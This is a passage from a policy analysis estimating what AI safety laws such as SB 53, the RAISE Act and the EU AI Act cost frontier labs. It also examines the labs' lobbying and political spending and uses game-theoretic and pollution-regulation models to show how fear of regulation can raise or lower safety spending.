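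In 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated from the Commission's figures that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the study behind those figures, replied that he had applied a worst-case cost to far too many companies. That cost was meant for companies that did none of the required work already, and most AI systems wouldn't count as high-risk. The Commission made its estimate before the European Parliament and the member states added the duties for general-purpose models, so neither side was estimating the cost of the rules that frontier labs now face.

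### What a month costs

Delay can cost far more than testing because a frontier model has a short commercial life. A rough formula shows how much:

cost of delay = K × (d / L) × (1 − r)

K is what the lab spent on training. It stands in for what the lab expects to earn, since a lab wouldn't normally train a model it expected to lose money on. The delay in months is d, and L is the number of months the model sells before a successor replaces it. Customers keep using the older model during the delay, so the last term, r, is that model's earnings as a fraction of what the new one would have earned.

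Suppose a $25 billion model would sell for 12 months. If the older model earns nothing during a one-month delay, the delay costs a twelfth of $25 billion, or about $2.1 billion, which is 83 times Alexander's testing cost. If the older model earns 80 percent of what the new one would have, the loss falls to about $420 million, or 17 times the testing cost.

Both results depend on the successor arriving on its original date. If the successor is also delayed by a month, the first model is still sold for its full year, and the lab receives the same money a month later. At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, waiting a month for $25 billion costs about $210 million.

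| Cost | $25 billion model | $75 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Testing (Alexander's estimate) | $25 million | $25 million |
| All compliance (1 percent, from lab staff) | $250 million | $750 million |
| One month's delay, successor also a month late | $210 million | $630 million |
| One month's delay, older model earns 80 percent as much | $420 million | $1.25 billion |
| One month's delay, older model earns nothing | $2.1 billion | $6.3 billion |

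The 12 months, the 80 percent and the 10 percent are assumptions, and a model that stays competitive for only six months would double the figures in the last two rows. But a month's delay is expensive in every row. One percent of the training cost would pay for less than four days of delay if the older model earned nothing, and about 18 days if it earned 80 percent as much as the new one, so the lab staff who suggested 1 percent can't have been thinking of a long delay.

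This helps explain why Zuckerberg would rather give officials partly trained models, which they could test before the finished model is ready to sell. The Cato Institute (2026) contrasts his approach with federal screening of frontier models for up to a month, so he didn't invent the one-month figure. But neither state law imposes such a wait, and the tests that SB 53 requires a lab to summarize can run while engineers finish other work.

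Labs also survive delays of this length. In March 2026 Meta postponed a new model to at least May because it fell short of rivals' models in internal tests (Small, 2026, *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues*). The company expected to spend up to $135 billion on AI that year. The costliest delay in the table, $6.3 billion, is under 5 percent of that. A company loses less by holding back a weak model than a strong one, and Meta chose when to delay. Still, it is hard to call a month's delay ruinous for a company that can delay voluntarily and keep spending on this scale.

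### How much of the lead over China

Alexander used his cost estimate to calculate how much regulation would shrink the American lead over China. He assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power, which he treated as a lead of one to two years. If present and likely future safety laws added 2 percent to the cost of training, the advantage in computing power would fall from 10 times to about 9.8 times. If the lead in time scales with the logarithm of that advantage, as his conversion implies, it would shrink by about three to six days.

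A compulsory wait, by contrast, could shorten the American lead however many chips the Americans have. If officials held every American release for a month and Chinese developers faced nothing similar, the gap between releases would shrink by up to a month. That is 4 to 8 percent of a lead of one to two years, but a third of a three-month lead. A short lead is more plausible now than when Alexander dismissed it in 2025, since Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) describes technology leads that "can be measured in weeks".

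Two things reduce the damage from a delayed release. A lab can use the unreleased model for its own research while it waits, so a month's delay needn't set back the next model by a month. Chinese developers who train on the outputs of American models would also have to wait. But neither would stop customers around the world from adopting a Chinese model during that month, which is a reasonable worry for a company that wants its open models to become the standard.

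Chip exports would probably reduce the American lead over China much more than any of the safety laws Alexander considers. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that allowing advanced chip sales to China would cut the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about 2 times. By the same conversion, going from 10 times to 2 times would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Yet Nvidia has lobbied for permission to make such sales, and Alexander complains that David Sacks, a venture investor who became Trump's AI adviser, opposed safety rules because of China while working to loosen export controls.

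Nvidia replies that buying American chips keeps Chinese companies from developing their own. Alexander thinks the historical record contradicts this, since China wants its own chip industry either way. Even if he is right, the inconsistency doesn't make the argument about regulation wrong, but it is a reason to doubt that opposition to safety rules comes mainly from fear of China.

### What a penalty costs

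Legal exposure differs from the other two costs because a lab can usually avoid it by obeying the law. The expected cost is the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size, plus what the lab spends on lawyers to keep that chance low.

A lab would need more than 2,000 maximum penalties under SB 53 to match the $2.1 billion loss for one month. European fines can be much larger. Meta's advertising revenue is about $237 billion a year at the quarterly rate above, and 3 percent of that is roughly $7 billion, more than the most expensive delay in the table. Avoiding a 5 percent chance of such a fine would be worth about $360 million. The Commission would have to find a serious breach before it sought anything near the maximum, but a careful company can't rule that out, especially if it finds the rules unclear.

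American states have considered heavier penalties too. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have allowed fines for violations that led to serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $25 billion of computing power to train, the first fine could have reached $2.5 billion. The law that California eventually passed has a maximum fine of $1 million, but someone who formed an opinion of AI regulation during the fight over SB 1047 would have had good reason to think the penalties were large.

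A large lab could afford to comply with fifty separate state regulations, even under very pessimistic assumptions. If every state required its own $25 million of testing and a lab could never reuse a result, the total would be $1.25 billion, or 5 percent of the cost of a $25 billion training run. In practice, a lab would reuse most of the work. Fifty separate waiting periods would be a much more serious problem than the testing costs if they ran one after another.

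### Who could be ruined

Complying with SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not ruin Google, Meta or any company of that size, even if it cost several times more than Alexander's informants thought. The European rules could lead to a painful fine or keep a model out of a large market, but a fine of 3 percent of turnover doesn't bankrupt a profitable company.

A fixed cost matters more to a smaller company. At $500 million in annual revenue, where the heavier American duties begin, $25 million is 5 percent of revenue. That could turn a thin profit into a loss, though companies below the threshold escape those duties. The stricter European duties start at 10²⁵ training operations, whatever the company's revenue. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 7 million hours to reach that total, which would cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. A small developer could thus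 face the stricter duties after a final training run that cost less than Alexander's testing bill. Such a company would surely find a cheaper way to test its model than a large one would, but the complaint about fixed costs is worth taking seriously in its case.

Delay is most dangerous for a company with one product and little cash. A start-up with $300 million in the bank that loses $30 million a month will run out of money in ten months. If a regulator holds up its only new model for three of those months, the company may have to ask investors for money before it has anything to show them. A rule that sets a fixed deadline for officials is much easier to plan for than one that lets them take as long as they like.

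Proposals for review before release differ greatly in how much time they could add. Pielemeier and colleagues describe a plan from Google under which developers would themselves certify a significantly more capable model to an industry-funded body supervised by the government. Officials would have no general power to block the model, and the plan need not add much time. Anthropic favors giving officials the power to block releases, which could add much more time, but if this worked as intended, it would delay only models that officials found dangerous.

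Some of the heaviest burdens fall on companies that aren't frontier labs. Alexander's example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024. He says it required schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI for decisions to assess it every year for discrimination and to offer people an appeal. He thinks such a law could keep small organizations from using AI and leave whole markets to companies with good lawyers. A small firm's experience with that kind of rule is poor evidence of how SB 53 affects OpenAI.

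### If the rules tighten

An executive can accept all these figures and still fear regulation, because a law that costs little to comply with may lead to one that costs much more. Once a state has an office that receives safety reports, legislators can give that office the power to demand changes or delay releases. Planning a large training run and building the data center for it can take years, so a lab has to think about rules that don't exist yet.

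Alexander considered this objection and expected the next round of rules to require outside audits and devices that show where chips are. He guessed that these would add perhaps another 1 percent to the cost of training, but allowed that his guess might be ten times too low and that there might be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 percent would multiply the cost of training by about 2.6 and reduce the tenfold advantage over China to less than fourfold. On his conversion, that is a loss of 5 to 10 months. A country could lose its lead under regulation on this scale, but such regulation would be far heavier than anything now in force.

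Even a small chance of a future delay can outweigh the present costs. If a month's delay would cost $2.1 billion, a 1.2 percent chance of a compulsory month-long review has an expected cost of about $25 million, the same as the testing. An executive who put the chance at 10 percent would expect to lose about $210 million per model, and could sensibly oppose a harmless reporting law if the law made such a review more likely.

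It is uncertain whether mild laws lead to harsh ones. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, then agreed to remove it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* that both options officials were considering in early September 2026 were run by industry. Alexander argues that mild laws could prevent harsh ones, because governments overreact after disasters. If a modest testing law stopped an attack that would have caused a panic, the labs might escape a much stricter law. An executive who expects the disaster to happen anyway would give that argument little weight.

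## What lobbying records show about the belief

Lobbying costs money, while an executive can exaggerate a fear in an essay for free, so lobbying should be better evidence of what a company wants from legislators. American companies that employ lobbyists in Washington must report every quarter roughly how much they spent on lobbying, which subjects and bills their lobbyists worked on, which parts of government they contacted, and who did the work. But the form has no field for the company's position, so a company that opposed a bill and one that supported it could file identical reports.

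### What a report leaves out

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June lists 25 subjects under the computer industry alone. Two cover AI legislation and AI oversight in general, while at least six concern export controls, chip security or distillation. The company's lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury departments. The report shows that they worked on the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill about export controls, but not what they asked for. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the last quarter of 2025 discloses less. It reports $890,000 in lobbying expenses and describes its subjects in a few words, such as "cybersecurity" and "copyright", without naming a bill.

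Companies estimate the amounts and round them to the nearest $10,000. They can also choose between three accounting methods. Anthropic uses the lobbying law's definition, which covers only federal work. A company that uses the tax code's definition also counts its work on state legislation, so two companies' totals may not cover quite the same work.

Trade associations file their own lobbying reports, which don't show what each member wanted. Election spending is reported separately to the Federal Election Commission, and some political nonprofits don't have to name their donors. The spending left out of a company's lobbying reports can exceed the total in them. Anthropic gave $40 million to one political group in 2026, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about 11 times what the company spent on federal lobbying in the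 first half of the year.

Federal totals also miss most lobbying in state capitals. They don't reveal 2024's biggest fight over AI safety law, the one over California's SB 1047. Axios (2024) reported that while the legislature was debating the bill that summer, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending fell from $460,000 to $430,000 a quarter and Anthropic's rose from $150,000 to $220,000.

### The newest figures

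The *Financial Times* counted $2.22 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI and $3.53 million by Anthropic in the first half of 2026, according to a Korean news report, *'AI 안전' 놓고 갈린 빅테크⋯경쟁사끼리도 손잡았다* (정, 2026). The quarterly filings add up to both totals. Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million for the first quarter, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives $1.97 million for the second. OpenAI spent $1.02 million in the first quarter, according to the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, and $1.2 million in the second.

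A year earlier, OpenAI had spent $1.18 million, according to the anonymous research site Ithildin, and Anthropic had spent about $1.27 million. OpenAI's total therefore rose by nearly 90 percent, and Anthropic's almost tripled.

The quarterly figures below for the larger companies come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* gives half-year totals for Google and Microsoft, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* gives most of the totals for 2025.

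| Company | April to June 2026 | First half of 2026 | All of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million | $13.1 million | $26.3 million |
| Google | $3.57 million | $6.5 million | $13.1 million (Alphabet) |
| Microsoft | $2.69 million | about $5 million | $9.4 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | $3.53 million | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million | about $2.6 million | $4.9 million |
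| OpenAI | $1.2 million | $2.22 million | $3.0 million |

Other counts are higher. Issue One gives $5.3 million for Google's parent, Alphabet, in the second quarter, perhaps because it includes affiliates that file their own reports. For July to September, POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter. That implies $6.1 million for the previous quarter, but the three companies reported only $4.4 million. POGO may have added the reports of outside lobbying firms, which could count some money twice, so the increase is more informative than the total. Meta spent $5.9 million from July to September, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

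These companies would have hired lobbyists even if nobody had proposed a safety law, so these sums don't show how much they spent resisting safety rules. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's online safety and privacy, which mostly concern its social networks. Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon early in 2026 over how the military could use its models, and in June the Commerce Department restricted their export. OpenAI's lobbying spending was highest in the quarter when the government was delaying its newest model.

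### California's SB 1047

Letters and public statements show positions that the lobbying reports leave out. In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Anthropic wrote to him in July that it would support the bill if he made changes, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting penalties to cases where harm had occurred. The legislature made many of the changes Anthropic asked for, and Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain.

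OpenAI opposed even the amended version. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that the federal government should make such rules. Wiener replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it had its offices, and that Kwon hadn't criticized a single provision.

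Wiener's reply is strong. A lab worried about a particular cost would normally name it and suggest something cheaper, as Anthropic did. Kwon wrote mostly about competitiveness and very little about the bill itself. His letter is also somewhat at odds with Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. OpenAI could consistently want a federal license and no state law, but a company risks little by asking for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass soon.

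Meta and Google also wrote to Wiener with objections. Meta, which releases open models, warned that the bill's liability rules would discourage them, a concern that a closed lab wouldn't share. Microsoft and Nvidia were less visibly involved. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his company, xAI.

Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, which was not the companies' main complaint. The veto doesn't prove that opponents' warnings about competition persuaded him.

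### A cheaper bill, and less opposition

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Anthropic endorsed it that September but said it would have preferred a federal law. OpenAI's position was less definite. In August its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had asked Newsom to treat a lab as compliant if it signed the European code of practice or agreed to work with the federal government on testing. The final law includes a small part of what Lehane requested, since it lets California accept incident reports made under a suitable federal rule instead of those made under the state's own.

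TechNet, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill. Before passing it, the legislature removed a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. After Newsom signed it, OpenAI welcomed the law's path toward federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Meta had pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to two political committees of its own, one of them for California, according to Issue One.

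New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. In June 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complained that the bill was too broad and that multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. The legislature's version applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training, so the companies at risk would have been small only in comparison with Google or OpenAI. It allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Hochul's amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million, and in December Anthropic and OpenAI supported the amended bill while asking for a federal law.

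In both states, the companies became friendlier to the bill as it became cheaper to comply with. This looks like ordinary bargaining over cost and is hard to reconcile with the belief that any state safety law would ruin a lab. Once they could no longer stop the laws, the companies may also have praised them to stay on good terms with two powerful governors, so the praise is weaker evidence of what they believed than the amendments they asked for beforehand.

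### Preemption

Companies that ask for "one federal standard" to override state laws may want to avoid conflicting duties, or they may want almost no duties at all. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield labs from state laws if they cooperated voluntarily with the federal government, citing competition from China. Google also asked for federal preemption that month. In June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has also called for a single federal rule.

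Amodei opposed the moratorium in *The New York Times* as too blunt and proposed a federal disclosure standard instead. So Anthropic objected only to removing state rules before Congress had written national ones. The Senate struck the moratorium almost unanimously, but preemption stayed near the top of the companies' agenda. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026) describes it as a dominant lobbying subject in 2025, and AI-related lobbying income reached a record that autumn.

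OpenAI's later conduct fits poorly with a fear that any delay would be fatal. In June 2026 it backed an executive order that lets labs give the government up to 30 days to test a model's cyber abilities before release, according to the Revolving Door Project. Zuckerberg considers a month's delay dangerous. Participation is voluntary, so OpenAI could presumably withdraw if a rival used the time to overtake it. Its support suggests that a month's delay is tolerable when a lab can choose it, but is weaker evidence about a delay required by law.

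### The political committees

Both sides of the fight over AI regulation have built super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. Its main donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the network's aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the legislators who push them.

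On the other side, Public First Action, a nonprofit with several super PACs, supports candidates who favor regulation. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million early in the year and another $20 million in July. A spokesman said the first gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs.

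These two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act and then ran for Congress, losing in June 2026. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025. Its leaders argued that state laws like his would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks together spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores.

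Leading the Future advertised against Bores partly over his past work at Palantir, which sells software to the immigration authorities. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's main donors. The donors evidently cared enough about AI regulation to spend millions against one legislator, but the campaign's organizers don't seem to have thought fear of losing to China would win votes in Manhattan.

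Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, similarly concludes that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs got poor results for the $250 million they spent together. These results don't show that the donors' fears were insincere, because the donors gave the money before they knew the outcome.

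Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and nonprofits before the midterms. That figure overstates spending against regulation because it includes Anthropic's donations to groups that support regulation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

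### How much fear the money reveals

A lab can oppose a bill because it sincerely fears ruin, wants to avoid ordinary costs or seeks an advantage over rivals. The size of its lobbying budget is little help in telling which. The highest estimate in the previous section puts the cost of a month's delay to a $25 billion model at $2.1 billion. OpenAI spends about $4.4 million a year on lobbying, which would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of one such delay by 0.2 percentage points, so an executive only mildly worried about regulation could still approve that budget.

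The labs' spending on lobbying is, if anything, small for companies that expect ruin. The Campaign Legal Center values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. An executive who saw a 0.1 percent chance that a law would destroy such a company would expect to lose about $1 billion, more than 200 times what OpenAI spends on lobbying each year. But a company that expects ruin might still spend little, because more lobbyists might achieve nothing and it can leave much of the work to trade associations and wealthy investors. The $125 million given to Leading the Future is better evidence of strong feelings about regulation, though many of the donors don't run a lab.

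What a company asks for when it lobbies reveals more than how much it spends. A company that fears ordinary costs should ask for lower fines, fewer duplicate reports or more time, and should accept a bill once it gets them. Most of the conduct in California and New York fits this pattern. A company seeking advantage should support duties that its rivals would find harder to meet. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that "you get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Meta's defense of open models and Anthropic's support for rules close to its existing practice might both be examples of this.

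The best evidence that a company sincerely fears ruin would be its opposition to a rule that imposed light duties and applied to every rival. Kwon's letter about SB 1047 comes closest, but the duties in that bill weren't light. Support for regulation is equally ambiguous, even when a company backs it with $40 million. According to 정, the *Financial Times* concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic want both to prevent excessive regulation and to influence the rules that do pass.

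### Lobbying beside safety budgets

No frontier lab has published its safety spending in dollars, so nobody can properly compare a lab's lobbying with its safety spending. Anthropic comes closest, with a figure of 6 percent of research compute spent on safety over eight days. If that share held all year, every $1 billion of research compute would include $60 million for safety. The company's two political gifts and its lobbying in the first half of the year come to $43.5 million. A company of Anthropic's size almost certainly uses more than $1 billion of research compute a year, so its safety compute probably costs more than its political gifts and lobbying.

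Meta's lobbying spending is public, but its safety spending is not. It spent $26.3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, close to the $25 million that Scott Alexander estimated for a lab's yearly safety tests. The match is a coincidence, because Alexander was estimating the cost of tests at a typical lab and Meta's lobbyists worked on many things besides AI. It therefore doesn't show that Meta spends as much on influencing laws as it would cost to comply with them.

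Even with exact figures for every lab, it would be hard to tell whether lobbying affects safety spending, because both tend to rise as a company grows. Lobbying also costs too little to crowd out safety work directly. The most Meta expected to spend on AI in 2026 was more than 5,000 times what it spent on lobbying in 2025. Anthropic spends more on lobbying than OpenAI does and asks for stricter rules, so a large lobbying budget doesn't show that a lab fears regulation. Some of the largest political donations also didn't come from labs. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations may show how strongly one executive feels about regulation, but they didn't reduce OpenAI's funding for safety research.

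## How the belief could lower or raise safety spending

Even cheap lobbying could lower a lab's safety spending by making a law less likely, which gives the lab less reason to prepare for one. The size of this effect depends on how much the lab gains by spending less on safety. A small game with invented numbers shows how lobbying and that gain together affect safety spending.

### Two labs and no regulator

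Two labs each choose high or low safety spending without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are expected profits in arbitrary units, with Lab A's profit first.

| | Lab B: high safety | Lab B: low safety |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A: high safety | 45, 45 | 31, 56 |
| Lab A: low safety | 56, 31 | 42, 42 |

If Lab B chooses high safety, Lab A gets 45 from high safety and 56 from low. If Lab B chooses low, Lab A gets 31 from high safety and 42 from low. Lab A therefore gets 11 more from low safety whatever Lab B does. Lab B faces the same choice, so both choose low and get 42 each, though they would each get 45 if both chose high. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The game has no regulator and no beliefs about regulation, so competition alone produces the low spending.

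In this game, a lab that switches from low to high safety loses 11, and its rival gains 14. The rival might gain customers, or benefit from a lower risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly suggests that real developers may underinvest in safety research because it has high upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to other companies.

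The labs can escape the dilemma if they play repeatedly. Suppose each lab chooses high safety until the other cheats, and then chooses low forever. A lab that cheats gains 11 once and loses 3 in every later round. Cooperation pays if the lab values a profit in the next round at least 11/14 (about 79 percent) as much as the same profit today. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies a richer game of this kind, in which two evenly matched firms can pause while safety research catches up. They pause if their models are only a little ahead of what safety research can handle, and race if the gap is large. Patience makes pausing more likely, but an executive who thinks the race will be over in a year has little reason to be patient.

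### A law that may arrive

Now suppose that a legislature is considering a safety bill. A lab with high safety spending could comply with it at no further cost, while a lab with low spending would have to pay 20 to catch up. Low spending still saves 11 today, but it risks the 20 later. If p is the probability that executives give to the law, high spending pays when

20 × p > 11, or p > 0.55

Suppose executives start out thinking that the law has a 0.7 chance of passing. After a lobbying campaign, they put the chance at 0.4. The expected cost of catching up falls from 14 to 8, which changes Lab A's profits as follows:

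| Lab B's choice | A high, p = 0.7 | A low, p = 0.7 | A high, p = 0.4 | A low, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High safety | 45 | 42 | 45 | 48 |
| Low safety | 31 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

At a probability of 0.7, each lab's payoff is 3 higher with high safety spending than with low, whatever the other lab does, while at 0.4 it is 3 higher with low spending. The lobbying therefore reverses both labs' choices, although the danger from their models and the competition between them haven't changed. It would have the same effect if the lobbyists had only convinced their own executives that the bill was likely to fail.

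The lobbying also lowers each lab's payoff from 45 to 34, because the labs no longer expect the law, and the threat of it had kept them from undercutting each other. They would still want to lobby if the law also imposed a large loss on labs that had prepared for it, such as through a compulsory wait before each release. If lobbying lowered the probability of that loss by 0.3, it would be worth giving up the 11 as long as the loss was more than about 37.

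### What kind of cost executives fear

The threshold of 0.55 is the saving today divided by the cost of catching up later. If executives believed catching up would cost 40, the threshold would fall to 0.275, and they would invest early even with p at 0.4. An exaggerated fear of regulation can therefore raise safety spending, as long as executives think preparing early would spare them that cost.

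A compulsory wait would delay even a prepared lab. Fear of one gives executives a reason to lobby, but it doesn't directly affect how much they spend on safety. It lowers that spending only if the lobbying works, or if executives think it has worked.

Moderate fear of regulation can raise safety spending, but fear of certain ruin lowers it. If executives are sure that a law would close their company however well it had prepared, the 20 they could save is worthless to them, so they may as well take the 11 today. The lobbying record in California and New York looks more like moderate fear.

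### How fear could reduce safety work

A law can also lower safety spending when it is almost certain to arrive. If it will apply only to models released after a certain date, a lab has a reason to release sooner. The European AI Act gave providers until August 2027 to make general-purpose models comply if they were on the market before 2 August 2025. A lab with a model almost ready that July could gain two more years to comply by skipping a few weeks of tests. A more likely law could therefore reduce safety spending in this case, although it increases spending in the two-lab game.

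Executives may also worry that safety tests will produce evidence against them. If a lab finds that its model can help someone build a weapon, a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer can later ask what the lab did about it, whereas a lab that never ran the test can say it didn't know. Companies that pollute have faced the same problem for decades, and many American states have passed laws that keep their environmental self-audits confidential or reduce the penalties for violations they report. Supporters hoped companies would inspect themselves more often, while critics expected polluters to use the laws to avoid accountability. At AI labs, the worry might reduce what researchers write down more than what they test, which would still do harm because engineers can't easily fix a problem that nobody recorded.

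Fear of regulation could also change how executives see their safety staff. Safety researchers produce the findings that legislators quote when they argue for a bill. An executive who considers the bill a threat to the company might start to think of these researchers as helping the other side, and then leave them out of meetings or give their open positions to another team. This could happen without anyone estimating how likely the bill is to become law, and economic models rarely include it.

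### How fear could add safety work

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) mentions fear of costly regulatory action as one of the few profit motives for developing AI safely, but warns that competition may outweigh this fear. The simplest way to act on this motive is to prepare early, as in the two-lab game. For example, a lab that expects a law to require tests for biological weapons can hire biologists before its rivals start bidding for them.

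A lab may also spend on safety to make a law look unnecessary, or to build a reputation that helps it with customers and officials. Innes and Sam (2008) describe several such motives in their work on companies that voluntarily cut pollution. A company with a good record may face fewer inspections, avoid liability or escape a boycott. It may also hope that its example will lead to stricter standards, which would raise its rivals' costs. Companies could therefore pay for the same safety work either to prevent a law or to get one passed.

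The liability motive is weak for a company whose assets are much smaller than the damage it might cause. Such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, can ignore most of the risk of being sued because it could not pay the full amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that the major AI developers are judgment-proof. It also predicts that courts would often struggle to hold a developer liable for harm caused by many interacting AI systems, because it would be hard to prove which system was responsible.

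Labs with these motives have more reason to do safety work that outsiders can see. A published evaluation may impress a legislator, while better access controls on model files may prevent more harm but go unnoticed outside the lab. Labs could therefore increase visible safety work partly by taking resources from less visible work.

### Self-regulation to prevent a law

Economists studied these motives in polluting industries long before anyone applied them to AI. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the fact that organizing and campaigning for a law is expensive. If companies voluntarily cut pollution enough, a law would add too little to be worth a campaign, so people who want less pollution don't start one.

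Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, work out how this depends on the probability of a law. In their model, an industry can cut its pollution by an amount z at a cost of z². An environmental group values the cut at z, and the regulator wants the largest possible difference between value and cost, which means a cut of one half. The group must pay k to campaign for a law, and the campaign succeeds with probability p. If the industry has already made a voluntary cut of V, the group can expect to gain only p × (½ − V) from campaigning. The industry can therefore keep it from campaigning by choosing

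V = ½ − k/p

This costs the industry V². If it does nothing, it faces a probability p of a law that costs it ¼. It makes the voluntary cut only when V² is less than p/4. For a campaign cost of 0.05, the formulas give these results:

| Chance that a campaign succeeds | Voluntary cut needed | Cost of the cut | Expected cost of doing nothing | Industry's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.028 | 0.038 | Makes the cut |
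| 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.141 | 0.100 | Does nothing |
| 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.191 | 0.200 | Makes the cut |

When a campaign is unlikely to succeed, the industry can prevent it with a small, cheap gesture. When a campaign would almost certainly succeed, the industry will have to pay for most of the cut anyway, so it may as well act first and make a slightly smaller one. If the probability of success is between about 0.17 and about 0.75, it is cheaper for the industry to wait and risk a campaign.

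The single threshold in the two-lab game is therefore too simple if safety work can prevent a law as well as prepare for one. Lobbying that lowered the probability of a law from 0.8 to 0.4 would end the industry's voluntary effort. Lowering it from 0.7 to 0.4, as in the two-lab game, would change nothing, because the industry does nothing at either level. If lobbying then lowered it to 0.15, some of the effort would return. Lyon and Maxwell suggest that an industry may therefore act when a law is first discussed, stop for some years and act again when the law is close.

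They also find that uncertainty about the campaigners' costs can raise or lower the voluntary cut. In their simulations, greater uncertainty raises the cut from 0.32 to 0.37 when campaigning is expensive on average, but lowers it from 0.45 to 0.39 when campaigning is cheap. A weak or vague threat can sometimes lead an industry to do more voluntarily than the usual advice about credible threats suggests.

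The model treats the industry as one decision-maker, but frontier labs decide separately. If one lab's safety work prevents a law, labs that did nothing benefit too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would cost each of two labs 30 however well they had prepared. If one lab spent 11 on safety, it could lower the law's probability by 0.2. That would save each lab an expected 6, or 12 in total. Together the labs would gain 1, but the lab that paid would lose 5. Rival labs are therefore likely to do less to prevent a law than Lyon and Maxwell's united industry would.

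### Evidence from polluters

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals in American states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, since a campaign for regulation should be easier to organize where there are more members. Companies reduced their toxic releases faster in states with higher membership. This fits the theory, but companies there may also have cut releases because people were more likely to refuse a polluter's products, or because their own managers were more likely to care about pollution.

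The metal-finishing industry, made up mostly of small companies that plate and coat metal parts, provides a test with a specific regulation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed new limits on the industry's wastewater in 1995 and stricter ones in 2001. It dropped the industry from the final rule in 2003, after its analysis showed that half of the shops doing this work for other companies would close. The companies thus had good reason to fear ruin from a rule that never applied to them.

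Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2009), in *Evaluating the role of EPA policy levers*, studied air emissions from 199 of these plants. They used air emissions because few of the plants reported releases to surface water, and the processes that pollute the water also release chemicals into the air. Average air emissions fell by 49 percent between 1995 and 2003. Plants that moved away from the chemicals covered by the proposed rule cut their total emissions more, both after the first proposal and around the time of the stricter one.

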